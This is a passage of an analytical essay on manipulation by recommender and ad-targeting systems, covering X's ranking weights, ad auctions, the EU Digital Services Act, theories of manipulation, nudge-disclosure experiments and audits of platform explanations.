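# Transparency and human control as defences against manipulation by AI systems

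## How ranking and targeting systems influence choices

Recommender systems select and order the posts, videos or products shown to each user. They assemble the home feeds of Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X, and the suggestions in online shops and film services. Advertising systems use data about people to decide who sees a paid message, a practice advertisers call targeting. Chatbots now do some of the same selecting, since a person who asks one for a hotel or a news summary often gets a single answer instead of a list. In each case, software chooses the small fraction of the available material that a person sees.

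Whoever runs a ranking or targeting system has some influence over what people buy, read and believe. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) uses its title phrase for a platform's ability to steer users' choices while also controlling the visibility that sellers and publishers need. Much of this influence is useful, since nobody could read the roughly 500 million posts that, by Twitter's count, its users wrote each day in 2023. The worry is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning (philosophers dispute whether it must also be covert). Two defences often proposed in law and research are transparency, which would let people see how the systems work, and human control, which would let people change what the systems do. Judging either defence requires knowing where in these systems the influence arises.

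### One request for a feed

X, called Twitter until 2023, is the large platform whose inner workings are easiest to follow. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its formula for ranking posts when it did so in 2023. He also found that the design is the standard one most major platforms use, so the steps apply fairly well to other feeds, though the numbers do not.

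When a user opens the "For You" feed, X's servers first gather candidate posts. Twitter said in 2023 that it pulled about 1,500 from a pool of hundreds of millions, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, the software looked at what people with similar habits had reacted to. It also compared embeddings, numerical profiles of users and posts that lie close together when interests match. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a post through the code X released in 2025 and give a figure of about 1,700 candidates. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, puts the number at a few thousand.

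A model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in each of several ways. The 2023 model produced ten probabilities per post, for likes, replies, reposts and other reactions. According to X (2026), its successor is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares, and also predicts negative reactions, such as blocking the author or reporting the post.

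The software then multiplies each probability by a number called the ranking weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. It then reduces some scores. In the August 2026 code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, which stops one prolific account from filling the screen. A post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%, which favours the accounts they chose to follow.

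Before scoring, filters drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words. After scoring, other filters remove spam and violent material, so the August code selects 50 posts in order to show 35.

Twitter adds advertisements last, but they can still change the order of the unpaid posts. According to JOPR's interpretation, the default setting regroups those posts so that advertisements appear only next to brand-safe material. In 2023 the whole process took less than a second and a half on average, and Twitter ran it about five billion times a day.

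### The ranking score

The middle of this process fits in one line. For a given user and a given post,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the ranking weight for that reaction. The probabilities come out of a trained model and differ for every pair of user and post. The weights are a decision by the company about how much each kind of reaction should count.

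A small example shows how much hangs on that decision. Suppose post A is a provocative claim about a local election and post B is a photograph of somebody's garden. The model gives A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. It gives B a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. Let a like be worth 1 and a reply 27, the ratio that Bekavac and Mayer cite from Twitter's 2023 release. Then:

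- A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 27 = 0.37
- B scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.002 × 27 = 0.254

The election post goes on top. Now cut the value of a reply to 5 and leave everything else alone:

- A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15
- B scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.002 × 5 = 0.21

The garden post ranks higher, although the user, the posts and the predictions are unchanged. The order of these two posts flips when a reply is worth exactly 12.5 likes.

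X has since crossed that line. The unofficial guide *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a like weight of 0.5 and a reply weight of 13.5, which gives the ratio of 27. The weights that X published in August 2026 were 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release. At that ratio of ten to one, A scores 0.10 and B 0.11. This does not necessarily mean that X's feed has become gentler, because the prediction model and the list of reactions also changed. JOPR also found that when two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20, which would put the election post back on top if both posts came from such accounts.

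X's ranking formula multiplies the weight of each action by the chance that the viewer will take it, so the weights are easy to misread on their own. In the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5 and a report of abuse has a weight of −234. People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov recounts that X's engineers added a correction to the code the next day. On average, the chance that a viewer will report a post is more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. If a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the formula adds 0.1 to the score for the possible like and subtracts about 0.023 for the possible report.

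A high weight does not guarantee that people will see more of something. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* that exposure also depends on how much of that material other users produce. The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's own reading of the public code, Mick lists four changes to the weight for "not interested" in the months after August 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. This is a weak source for any single figure, but Narayanan had already described frequent adjustment in 2023.

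### How advertisements reach people

Advertising delivery uses much the same calculation, but with money as a factor. The advertiser first chooses an audience, such as people in an age range or city, people with an interest the platform has inferred, a list of existing customers, or people who resemble those customers. This choice determines who is eligible to see the advertisement, but not which of those people will see it.

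Each time an advertising space opens on someone's screen, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisements whose audience includes that person. There may be many thousands, so a fast, rough model usually shortens the list before a slower one makes more accurate predictions. If advertisers pay per click, the platform earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks, so it multiplies each bid by its estimate of the chance that this person will respond. A lower bid can therefore win if the person is more likely to respond to that advertisement. Many platforms also add a term for the advertisement's quality.

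Suppose a shoe shop bids €2.00 for a click and a betting company bids €0.80. For one user, the platform predicts a 1% chance of a click on the shoe ad and a 5% chance of a click on the betting ad. It expects to earn 2 cents from showing the shoe ad and 4 cents from showing the betting ad, so it shows the betting ad, even though that bid is less than half the shoe shop's. For a neighbour with a 1% predicted chance of clicking on the betting ad, the platform expects to earn 0.8 cents from it and shows the shoe ad instead.

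A platform's predictions about who will click on an advertisement narrow the audience that the advertiser picked. A betting company might ask to reach all adults in a city. If people who struggle to stop gambling click on betting advertisements more than others do, and their past behaviour gives the model enough information to predict this, the platform's auction will tend to deliver the advertisements to them. This can happen without the advertiser asking for this group or any platform employee singling it out.

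Feeds and advertising also reinforce each other. When users spend more time in a feed, the platform has more advertising space to auction and more behaviour on which to base its predictions. Franck and Peitz classify the aims that can guide a platform's recommendations, using independent advice to the user as a benchmark. They list fifteen other aims, including engagement, paid recommendations and the creation of advertising space.

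### Steering that nobody planned

The gambling case is one example of a wider pattern. Twitter said in 2023 that it continuously trained its ranking model on users' interactions to increase positive engagement. In this field, engagement means measured reactions such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. In this kind of training, the platform repeatedly shows a post, records what the user does, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its next prediction more accurate.

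Suppose that posts which make people angry draw more replies. A model can learn this pattern from the data because it improves predictions, even if no engineer knows about it. A formula that gives replies a large weight then ranks angry posts higher. Users reply to them, which produces more data with the same pattern, and people who write posts notice what spreads and write more of it. After some months the feed is angrier than anyone at the company intended, although no rule in the code favours anger. X makes a similar point about its own system, though not as a warning, when it announces that it has removed every hand-built feature and most rules of thumb, and leaves the model to work out relevance from each user's history.

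Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating high-reach AI*, trace the problem to the choice of target. Designers have generally built personalisation to improve one measure across the whole system, such as revenue or the share of suggestions that users take up. A system can do well on such a measure while leading some people towards things that are bad for them in the long run. These targets can also serve users, since people reply to posts they value, and the negative weights for blocks and reports lower the ranking of some posts they hate.

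The influence of a ranking system depends heavily on which reactions it counts. People have to decide to reply to a post, but they may pause on one while scrolling without deciding to. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan welcomed the fact that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left out pauses, because rewarding them amplifies material that people cannot help staring at. By August 2026 the formula included viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second. That weight is small compared with the weight for a like, but viewing time can still matter because a model can predict many seconds of viewing for a video and only a slim chance of a like.

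The evidence on how far engagement ranking steers people in practice is mixed. Söderlund and colleagues cite a review of research on YouTube in which 14 of 23 studies found signs that recommendations could lead users towards problematic content. They also cite Facebook's internal finding that its recommendations prompted 64% of the times users joined extremist groups, though some of those users might have found the groups anyway. An experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, summarised in Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), avoids this problem. Turning on the algorithmic feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after a return to a chronological feed. The experiment shows that ranking can change opinions, but not whether anyone at X intended it to.

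A company can use the same ranking system to steer users deliberately. It can raise a weight, or multiply the scores of authors who pay it, as Twitter's 2023 code did for subscribers. Franck and Peitz observe that users and businesses often cannot tell whether a prominent position reflects relevance, payment or a platform's preference for its own products.

### Knowing and changing

That inability is the usual argument for transparency, which means giving a specified recipient usable information about how a system works or what it does. Different recipients need different information. A user may want to know why a certain post appeared, while the public can read published code or search an archive of advertisements. Researchers need data on what many people saw and did, auditors need internal documents and settings, and regulators need enough to decide whether a company has broken the law.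 Stray and colleagues group the possible disclosures under documentation, data, code and research, and stress that each suits some recipients better than others. A note under a post helps the person who reads it but gives a researcher almost no information about a country's feeds. Individual users cannot see effects that appear only across millions of people, so Söderlund and colleagues put their main hopes in disclosure to oversight bodies.

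Human control is the power to change what a system does. Users have a little of this power because they can mute an account, press "not interested", correct an interest the platform has wrongly inferred, or switch to another feed. The platform's staff have far more because they set the weights and decide which version goes live. Authorities can order a company to alter its design or fine it if it refuses.

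Transparency and control can each exist without the other. In the example of the two posts, if X tells a user that replies count 27 times as much as likes, the user knows more, but the election post still ranks first. If an employee lowers the weight on replies to 5, the garden post moves up, whether or not anyone hears about the change. A user who presses "not interested" without knowing what the button does has some control but hardly any transparency. The two support each other, since a regulator who cannot see the weights will struggle to say which one should change.

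### The Digital Services Act

Most of the evidence on how these defences work comes from experience with one law, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. It covers online intermediaries of every size but puts the heaviest duties on very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Bekavac and Mayer set out the articles that matter most for recommender systems. Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language (Article 27). Very large platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, such as harm to minors, public health, elections or fundamental rights (Articles 34 and 35). They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's traits,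 interests or behaviour (Article 38). They must give vetted researchers access to non-public data and explain the design of their systems to regulators on request (Article 40). They must also keep a public archive of advertisements and commission and pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission supervises very large platforms' compliance with these duties and can fine them. Most of the duties concern information, but platforms can offer a feed without profiling and reduce risks only by changing what their systems do.

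## Whether knowing about an influence removes it

A person might know exactly how a feed influences her and still be influenced by it. The usual argument for expecting the DSA's disclosure duties to reduce manipulation is that manipulation is hidden influence, so revealing the influence ends the manipulation. This argument combines a definition of manipulation with a prediction about how people behave, and the definition can be right even if the prediction is wrong. Whether a person who knowingly follows the feed's influence has been manipulated depends on whether manipulation is defined as necessarily hidden.

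### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known defence of the first claim in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They call an influence hidden if people are not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. They also hold that manipulation has to succeed, so a scheme that the target sees through is only attempted manipulation.

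Their reason concerns who makes the decision. Someone who offers arguments or a bonus for working late leaves the choice to the other person. Someone who makes a threat leaves only one acceptable option, but the victim still understands the situation and decides to give in. Manipulation gets around that understanding. In one of their examples, friends openly parade martinis in front of a person who ought not to drink. She is tempted, but she knows what they are doing and can take it into account. In another, friends want her to drink less, so they quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know she will see them. Only the second group manipulates her, even though it steers her towards what she thinks is best.

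On this account, transparency is a powerful defence against manipulation. Once a person knows that somebody wants her to do something, she takes that into account, and the decision is hers again. Read strictly, the definition may even be too easy for platforms to satisfy. If an explanation of the feed is one tap away, users could easily become aware of the influence, so it no longer counts as hidden, even if nobody opens the explanation.

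The account also requires that somebody intends the influence to stay hidden. If an advertising auction showed betting ads to people with a gambling problem, but nobody had chosen to target those people, it would not be manipulating them in this sense. The account therefore excludes much of the steering that worries critics of ranking systems.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. In Robert Noggle's 1996 theory, a person's beliefs should ideally be true, her desires should be for things she has reason to want, and her emotions should suit the situation. On this theory, manipulating her means pushing one of these away from its ideal. His example of open manipulation is Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness.

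On Noggle's theory, how much a disclosure helps depends on what the manipulator has disturbed. If a seller falsely claims that only two rooms are left, telling the customer the real number corrects the false belief. But if an advertisement has made someone far more afraid of burglars than the crime figures justify, she may stay just as frightened after learning that the advertiser meant to frighten her.

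In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes further cases of open manipulation. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt, although his tactic is obvious. An online marketing specialist starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. A moderate Republican on Twitter believes that the feed favours posts that stir up hostility, but still comes to resent the Left after reading it.

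Susser and his co-authors argue that in such cases, a target who knows about the influence is coerced if she cannot resist it, and has simply acted on bad reasons if she can resist it but does not. This fits the martinis fairly well but is less convincing for the marketing specialist. Nobody forced her to do anything, and the advertisements wore her down even though she never accepted them as a reason to have a child.

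Klenk also gives an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about examples like these. If manipulation must be hidden, a car dealer who plays on a customer's pride manipulates her only if she fails to notice, even though the dealer's words and intention are the same either way. It is odd that her alertness should decide whether the dealer is manipulating her. This view also invites people to blame the victim, who could have prevented the manipulation by paying attention. Klenk expects it to distort policy too, because governments will find it easier to educate the public than to regulate companies.

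A defender could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, so that the dealer's act would count as manipulation whether or not the customer notices. Klenk points out that Susser and his co-authors explicitly reject this definition.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons she may have for doing so. The manipulator need not be careless about anything else. Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested lazy people instead of clever schemers.

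On Klenk's account, whether a feed is manipulative depends on why the company built it as it did, not on what users know about it. Twitter's 2023 formula made a reply worth 27 likes. If the company would have picked that number whether or not the resulting order helped users see what was worth their time, then on this account the ranking was manipulative, even after Twitter published the formula. Publication might help outsiders find out about the company's motives, but it would not change them.

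An explanation can itself be manipulative on the indifference view. A company might, for instance, explain its feed in the wording that makes users trust it most, without caring whether the explanation helps them judge the feed. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that the indifference view accounts for this danger better than the rival view that manipulators exploit their targets' vulnerabilities.

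Klenk's account is broad enough to count many ordinary sales techniques as manipulation, along with some of the ways parents handle small children. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation is not always wrong. But a law against manipulation based on this account would need a separate test for harmful cases, and those enforcing it would have to establish what designers cared about, which is hard to do from outside. Klenk also suggests that machines may be able to influence people only by manipulating them, since most machines cannot grasp cause and effect, let alone reasons. That premise is much weaker for today's language models than for the systems Klenk had in mind.

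This dispute affects whether transparency is a sufficient defence against manipulation. If Susser and his co-authors are right, a platform can stop manipulating people by telling them what it is doing, but it may also have to change its practices if Noggle or Klenk is right.

### Experiments with declared nudges

Most of the direct evidence on whether an influence keeps working once people know about it comes from experiments on nudges. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely to be chosen without forbidding the others or changing their cost much. The most common kind is a default, such as a box that is already ticked. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "work best in the dark". This idea has some support in psychology, because people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom sometimes reassert it by doing the opposite of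 what that person wants.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017), in *Warning*, tested whether knowing about a default removes its influence. They asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording which medical treatment a person would want if she became too ill to say. The pre-ticked answers on some forms favoured comfort, while those on others favoured prolonging life as much as possible, even if that meant more pain. Half of the participants learned about the default before filling in the form. The rest learned about it afterwards and could then revise their answers.

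The wording of the warning matters because people often follow a default they take for advice, and a warning such as "we have ticked what we recommend" would only strengthen that tendency. Hagmann (2014), in *Warning*, a talk on the same experiment by one of its authors, explains that participants learned they had been put in one of two groups with different defaults. They therefore had no reason to read the ticked boxes as a recommendation, but the defaults still influenced their answers.

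Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 comparisons from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in all, in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*. Declared nudges influenced people's actual choices slightly more than undeclared ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). On a test, a difference of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

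The evidence does not establish that openness strengthens nudges. When Bruns and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, two methods gave estimates slightly below zero (−0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero) and a third gave 0.40. In the studies that also had a group with no nudge, declared and undeclared nudges worked equally well. The preregistered experiments showed a difference of only 0.04. Some of the largest effects came from messages that openly asked participants to help the researchers, which is as much a request for a favour as a disclosure. An earlier version of the analysis, *‘Fear of the Light’?* by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, pooled 19 studies and found no difference.

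The evidence favours the conclusion that declaring a default doesn't weaken it much. The environmental experiments are typical. They include three laboratory experiments on donations, with 333, 210 and 212 participants, published in 2018 by Bruns and another group of co-authors. Across all the environmental comparisons in the pool, the average difference between declared and undeclared nudges was 0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.07. Declaring a nudge also didn't measurably change how people felt about it, including whether they trusted its source or felt their freedom was threatened.

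Defaults may keep influencing people after they are disclosed because they work through inertia rather than secrecy. Leaving a ticked box alone takes no effort, and knowing why it is ticked does not make it easier to change. A warning could help people overcome this inertia by making them think about the choice, but it could also make the default look more like advice.

It is uncertain how far this applies to feeds and advertising. Defaults account for 88% of the comparisons, nearly all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory, and the stakes were mostly small or imaginary. The two field experiments, both about food, found a difference of 0.02. Many of the nudges also served causes that participants might well approve of, such as charity or health. People could react differently on learning that a company is steering them for profit, which is what advertising notices disclose.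 Labels on AI-written messages are different again, since they identify the writer and not the technique. Unlike a ticked box, a feed also makes new selections at every visit and adapts them to each user. Still, awareness did little in the simplest case, and anyone who claims that it alone will protect users has to explain why.

### When the platform can respond

In most of these experiments, researchers compared the same nudge with and without a declaration. But a company that has to explain its ranking can also change it. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) study the effects of such changes in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, using a mathematical model of an online shop with two products.

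Product B is familiar, and buyers know what it is worth to them. Product A is new, and is worth 1 to a buyer whom it suits and 0 to anyone else. The platform earns more on A and can tell from its data whether A suits a particular buyer. The buyer knows only the general probability that it does, called her prior belief. The platform decides in advance how often to put each product first when A suits the buyer and when it does not.

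The buyer looks at the first product. If it is A, the reviews and description may or may not reveal whether it suits her. She then either buys it or spends the time and effort to look at the second product. Some buyers cannot search, perhaps because they are in a hurry, and take the first product.

The order of the products therefore affects buyers in two ways. It steers them, because looking further takes effort, and it can inform them, because the platform knows something they don't. A secret ranking rule removes the second effect. If buyers took the first position as a sign that A suited them, the platform could sell more by putting A first for everybody. Buyers would expect this and learn nothing from the order. If the rule is transparent, buyers can see that the platform is bound by it, so a high position can persuade them.

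#### A worked example

Suppose B is worth 0.6, the search cost is 0.2, inspecting A reveals its value half of the time, and one buyer in five cannot search. The prior belief that A suits a buyer is 0.3, so of every 100 buyers, A suits 30 and B is better for the other 70.

If a buyer who can search sees A first and learns nothing from inspecting it, she can go on to B and end up with 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. She will therefore buy A only if she thinks there is at least a 40% chance that it suits her.

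When the rule is secret, the platform puts A first for all 100 buyers. The 20 who cannot search buy it. Of the 80 who can, 24 are suited to A, and 12 of them learn this and buy it. The other 68 either know that A is wrong for them or still think it has a 30% chance of suiting them, so they search and buy B. The platform sells A to 32 buyers in total.

With a transparent rule, the platform wants to raise that 30% to 40%, the level at which uninformed buyers stop searching. It can do this by putting A first for all 30 buyers whom A suits but for only 45 of the other 70, or about 64% of them. A buyer who sees A first then knows that she is one of 75 people, of whom A suits 30, and 30/75 is exactly 40%. Of these 75 buyers, 15 cannot search, so they buy A. Of the 60 who can search, 12 learn that A suits them and 30 learn nothing, and all 42 buy A. The other 18 learn that A does not suit them and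 move on to B. The platform therefore sells A to 57 buyers instead of 32.

Buyers also do better, and all of their gain comes from the 25 people who now see B first, each of whom is better off with B. The five who cannot search get something worth 0.6 instead of a product that is useless to them, and the other 20 no longer lose 0.2 by searching for B. The average payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.45 for buyers who cannot search, and from 0.49 to 0.54 for searchers. The 30 searchers who buy A without learning anything gain nothing on average, since the platform encourages them just enough to make buying A as good, on average, as moving on.

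In this example, knowing about the influence makes it stronger. Because buyers fully understand the ranking, the platform can sell the profitable product to 25 more of them. The transparent platform manipulates nobody on the hidden-influence account, but it may still do so on Klenk's, because it chose the order to earn its commission and would have chosen another if that had sold more. Buyers are better off whichever account is right, so a regulator who measured success by how little the platform could steer them would misjudge their welfare.

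#### When buyers start out sceptical

If the prior belief is lowered to 0.1, then to persuade uninformed buyers to take A when it comes first, the platform would have to put it first so rarely that only 19% of buyers would end up with it. The platform can do better by reversing the signal, so that being listed first counts as evidence against a product.

In an example with 1,000 buyers, A suits 100. The platform shows B first to all 100 of them and to 40 of the other 900. A searcher who sees B first can work out that A suits her with probability 100/140, or about 71%, which is just high enough for her to pay the search cost and look at A. (Looking at A is worth 0.7 times that probability plus 0.1, which at 71% equals the 0.6 she would get from buying B at once.) The other 860 buyers see A first and can infer that it is wrong for them. Searchers then move on to B, but buyers who cannot search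 can only buy A. The platform sells A to 26.8% of buyers, compared with 24% when its rule is secret.

The average payoff of buyers who cannot search falls from 0.100 to 0.084, because the platform now shows them B precisely when they would have preferred A. Searchers' average payoff falls slightly, from 0.430 to 0.428. Searchers would gain if inspecting A revealed its value less than about 46% of the time, because the information in the order would then be worth more to them than the extra effort.

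With these numbers, the switch from harmful to helpful transparency for buyers who cannot search comes at a prior belief of about 0.164. Between there and 0.4, transparency helps both groups. From 0.4 upwards the platform puts A first for everyone, as it would choose to do in secret. (The closing discussion in the paper of Boleslavsky and colleagues swaps the low and moderate cases, but their propositions and proofs support the order given here.)

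#### Transparent recommendations

A platform can also tell buyers directly which product suits them, with a label or a message. In the model, requiring the platform to be transparent about this advice too removes buyers' gains at moderate prior beliefs. The platform no longer needs the order of products to inform buyers, so it puts A first for everybody and uses the recommendation to persuade them.

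At a prior belief of 0.3, the platform recommends A to the same 75 buyers out of 100 and B to the other 25. But those 25 now see A first. The five who cannot search buy A despite the recommendation, and the 20 searchers pay 0.2 to reach B.

| Prior belief and rule | Payoff, buyers who cannot search | Payoff, searchers | A's share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, secret order | 0.30 | 0.49 | 32% |
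| 0.3, transparent order | 0.45 | 0.54 | 57% |
| 0.3, transparent order and recommendations | 0.30 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 0.1, secret order | 0.100 | 0.430 | 24% |
| 0.1, transparent order | 0.084 | 0.428 | 26.8% |
| 0.1, transparent order and recommendations | 0.100 | 0.430 | 34% |

Both groups end up exactly where they were under secrecy, while the platform sells more of A than under either of the other rules. This undoes the harm that a transparent order alone does to sceptical buyers. Boleslavsky and colleagues note that current transparency laws, including Article 27 of the DSA, do not exempt recommendations. They propose also requiring a platform that recommends a product to make that product easy to inspect and buy. Transparency alone would not regulate the platform's conduct in this way.

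A more surprising result in the same paper is that, when buyers are sceptical, a transparent platform may give the first position to a third product that is worse than B for buyers and also earns the platform less. This helps the platform because buyers are easily persuaded to look past the poor product, and they then find A. It pays only if the difference in commission is small.

All of this is theory, and the shop is much simpler than a real one. It has two products, the platform knows every buyer's best match, and everyone buys something. The assumption that matters most for transparency is that buyers understand what a product's position means. To reach the 40% in the example, a shopper would need to know how often the platform puts A first for people A suits and for people A doesn't suit, and then do the arithmetic. A shopper who learns from an Article 27 notice that the order depends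 on popularity and her past purchases cannot work out that figure.

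## Explanations and notices shown to users

On Facebook, the word "Sponsored" marks a post as an advertisement, and a menu on the post opens a panel called "Why am I seeing this ad?". According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024), Facebook introduced the panel in 2014 to list the advertiser's choices, such as an age range, a location or an interest. In 2023 it added a list of the user's activity that had influenced the choice of advertisement. TikTok has a similar panel for ordinary videos. When the panel launched, users tapped a question-mark icon to see reasons such as their previous interactions, according to the magazine Dazed.

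Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms of service, together with any options users have for changing them. The duty covers all online platforms, not only the very large ones (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The law firm Freshfields takes it to mean that platforms must explain why they suggest certain content and the relative importance of the parameters. They don't have to list every parameter, and search engines are exempt.

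A statement like this can be accurate and still give users little information about how their feed is ordered. In the earlier example of the election post and the garden photograph, a platform using either weighting could truthfully write that replies count for more than likes, even though the two weightings put different posts first.

Few people read terms of service. In the doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) reviewed the audit and risk reports of Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and concluded that all three were moving towards minimal compliance. Fabbri also found that Facebook's page on the main parameters behind its notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025.

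### Where the notices are

In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) examined the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. They recorded 210 notices about ranking, advertising or moderation, and counted the steps a user takes to reach each one. Of these, 18% were visible beside the relevant post or advertisement. Another 49% were in a menu or information panel, typically two steps away. A further 24% were on settings pages, a median of four steps away, and the remaining 9% were on policy pages, a median of five.

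| Subject of the notice | Notices | Visible beside the item | Links to a history, log or archive | Offers a way to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and recommendation | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and other rules | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Notices about ranking, which affects nearly everything in a feed, were the hardest to find and among the hardest to check. Guo and Wei call the general pattern "compliance by displacement", in which a platform provides the information but puts it where few people will see it. These percentages don't measure how often users see a notice, since a "Sponsored" label appears on every advertisement while a policy page may go unopened for years. The apps also vary by country and device and change over time, so the counts describe only the versions studied.

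About 41% of the notices in Guo and Wei's collection gave a reason for what the user saw, but only 13% described how the system worked. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* that the panels on Facebook and TikTok list broad categories of data without showing how much each one counted. More than half of the notices in the collection gave users no way to respond, and only 9% explained how far or how long a user's choice would apply. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that TikTok's most effective control, "Not Interested", is hard to find in the interface.

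### Whether the explanations are accurate

Guo and Wei did not check whether the notices were true. An outsider can check the explanations given for advertisements by buying some, since a buyer knows whom she asked the platform to target. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this on Facebook for *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They recruited 35 people through colleagues and families to install a browser extension that recorded advertisements and their explanations. They then placed advertisements for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, targeting attributes that Facebook had assigned to those people.

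Ninety-six of the researchers' campaigns reached at least one participant. Seventy-nine of these targeted people who had two or three attributes at once, but Facebook never showed more than one. If the attributes were of the same type, it showed the most common one. For an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), Facebook mentioned only video games. It never mentioned exclusions. When the researchers used an attribute supplied by the data broker Acxiom, Facebook named Acxiom but not the attribute.

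Some explanations were misleading in another way. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet Facebook told recipients that the advertiser might be looking for people who lived in the recipient's current location. Andreou and colleagues suspected that Facebook's software filled in the user's current location when the advertiser left that field empty, and they did not think the company meant to deceive anyone.

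Facebook's separate page of inferred interests had similar gaps. For 97% of the interests it explained, Facebook gave only a vague reason, such as that the user had clicked on a related advertisement, without identifying which one. The researchers also found 205 attributes that appeared in explanations of advertisements shown to a user but never on that user's page.

#### A true explanation that leaves out the main reason

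Suppose a betting company wants to reach people interested in gambling. Of every 1,000 users, 20 are interested in gambling, 450 in video games, and 15 in both. If the company targets only people with both interests, it misses 5 of the 20 people interested in gambling. But if Facebook follows the pattern that Andreou and colleagues observed, its explanation will look harmless because it will show only the more common interest, video games.

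The 15 recipients learn that the company wanted to reach people interested in video games. This is true, and without that interest they would not have been in the audience. But the explanation omits their interest in gambling, which distinguishes them from another 435 people who like video games but were not in the audience. A recipient who wants fewer betting advertisements might remove video games from her interests. She would no longer be in the audience for this campaign, but she would remain in the audience of every company that targeted an interest in gambling alone.

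#### Newer tests

Facebook has changed its ad explanation panel since 2018, and by 2024 the panel could show several interests at once. Over the same period, however, many advertisers stopped choosing interests. Facebook's owner, Meta, now offers them a tool called Advantage+, which looks for likely customers using past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar people. Advertisers who use it make very few choices for the panel to list.

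Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 advertisements, with their explanations, from 201 Facebook users in early 2024. Some were plainly local, such as those for nearby homes or health services. For 67% of the local advertisements, Facebook gave only generic criteria, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. It mentioned a user's interest for 17% and some online activity for 16%. The researchers also asked some participants to tell Facebook to show them less about parenting or weight control. When advertisements on those subjects still appeared, most of the explanations did not indicate why.

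Many of these explanations may accurately describe what the advertiser asked for, which was perhaps only to reach adults in the United States. They leave out Meta's prediction of who would respond, the factor that mattered in the earlier example of betting advertisements. Castleman and Korolova could not see which advertisers had used Advantage+, so their account of why the explanations were so generic is probably right but unproven. The newer list of the user's activity could supply some of the missing information. But Meta generates that list with machine-learning models similar to those that deliver the advertisements, so the list is an estimate.

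Some of TikTok's explanations were false. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts, so they knew everything each account had done. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. TikTok also included some generic reasons in every explanation, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, which don't explain why one popular video appeared instead of another. TikTok may have corrected its explanations since then.

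Wu and colleagues designed a more informative panel for a mock-up of TikTok. A coloured icon on each video shows which kind of data contributed most to the recommendation, and roughly how much. The 19 people who tried it said features like this helped them understand the feed. The mock-up had no working recommender system behind it, so the study could not show whether a platform could calculate those shares accurately.

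### Whether notices change what people do

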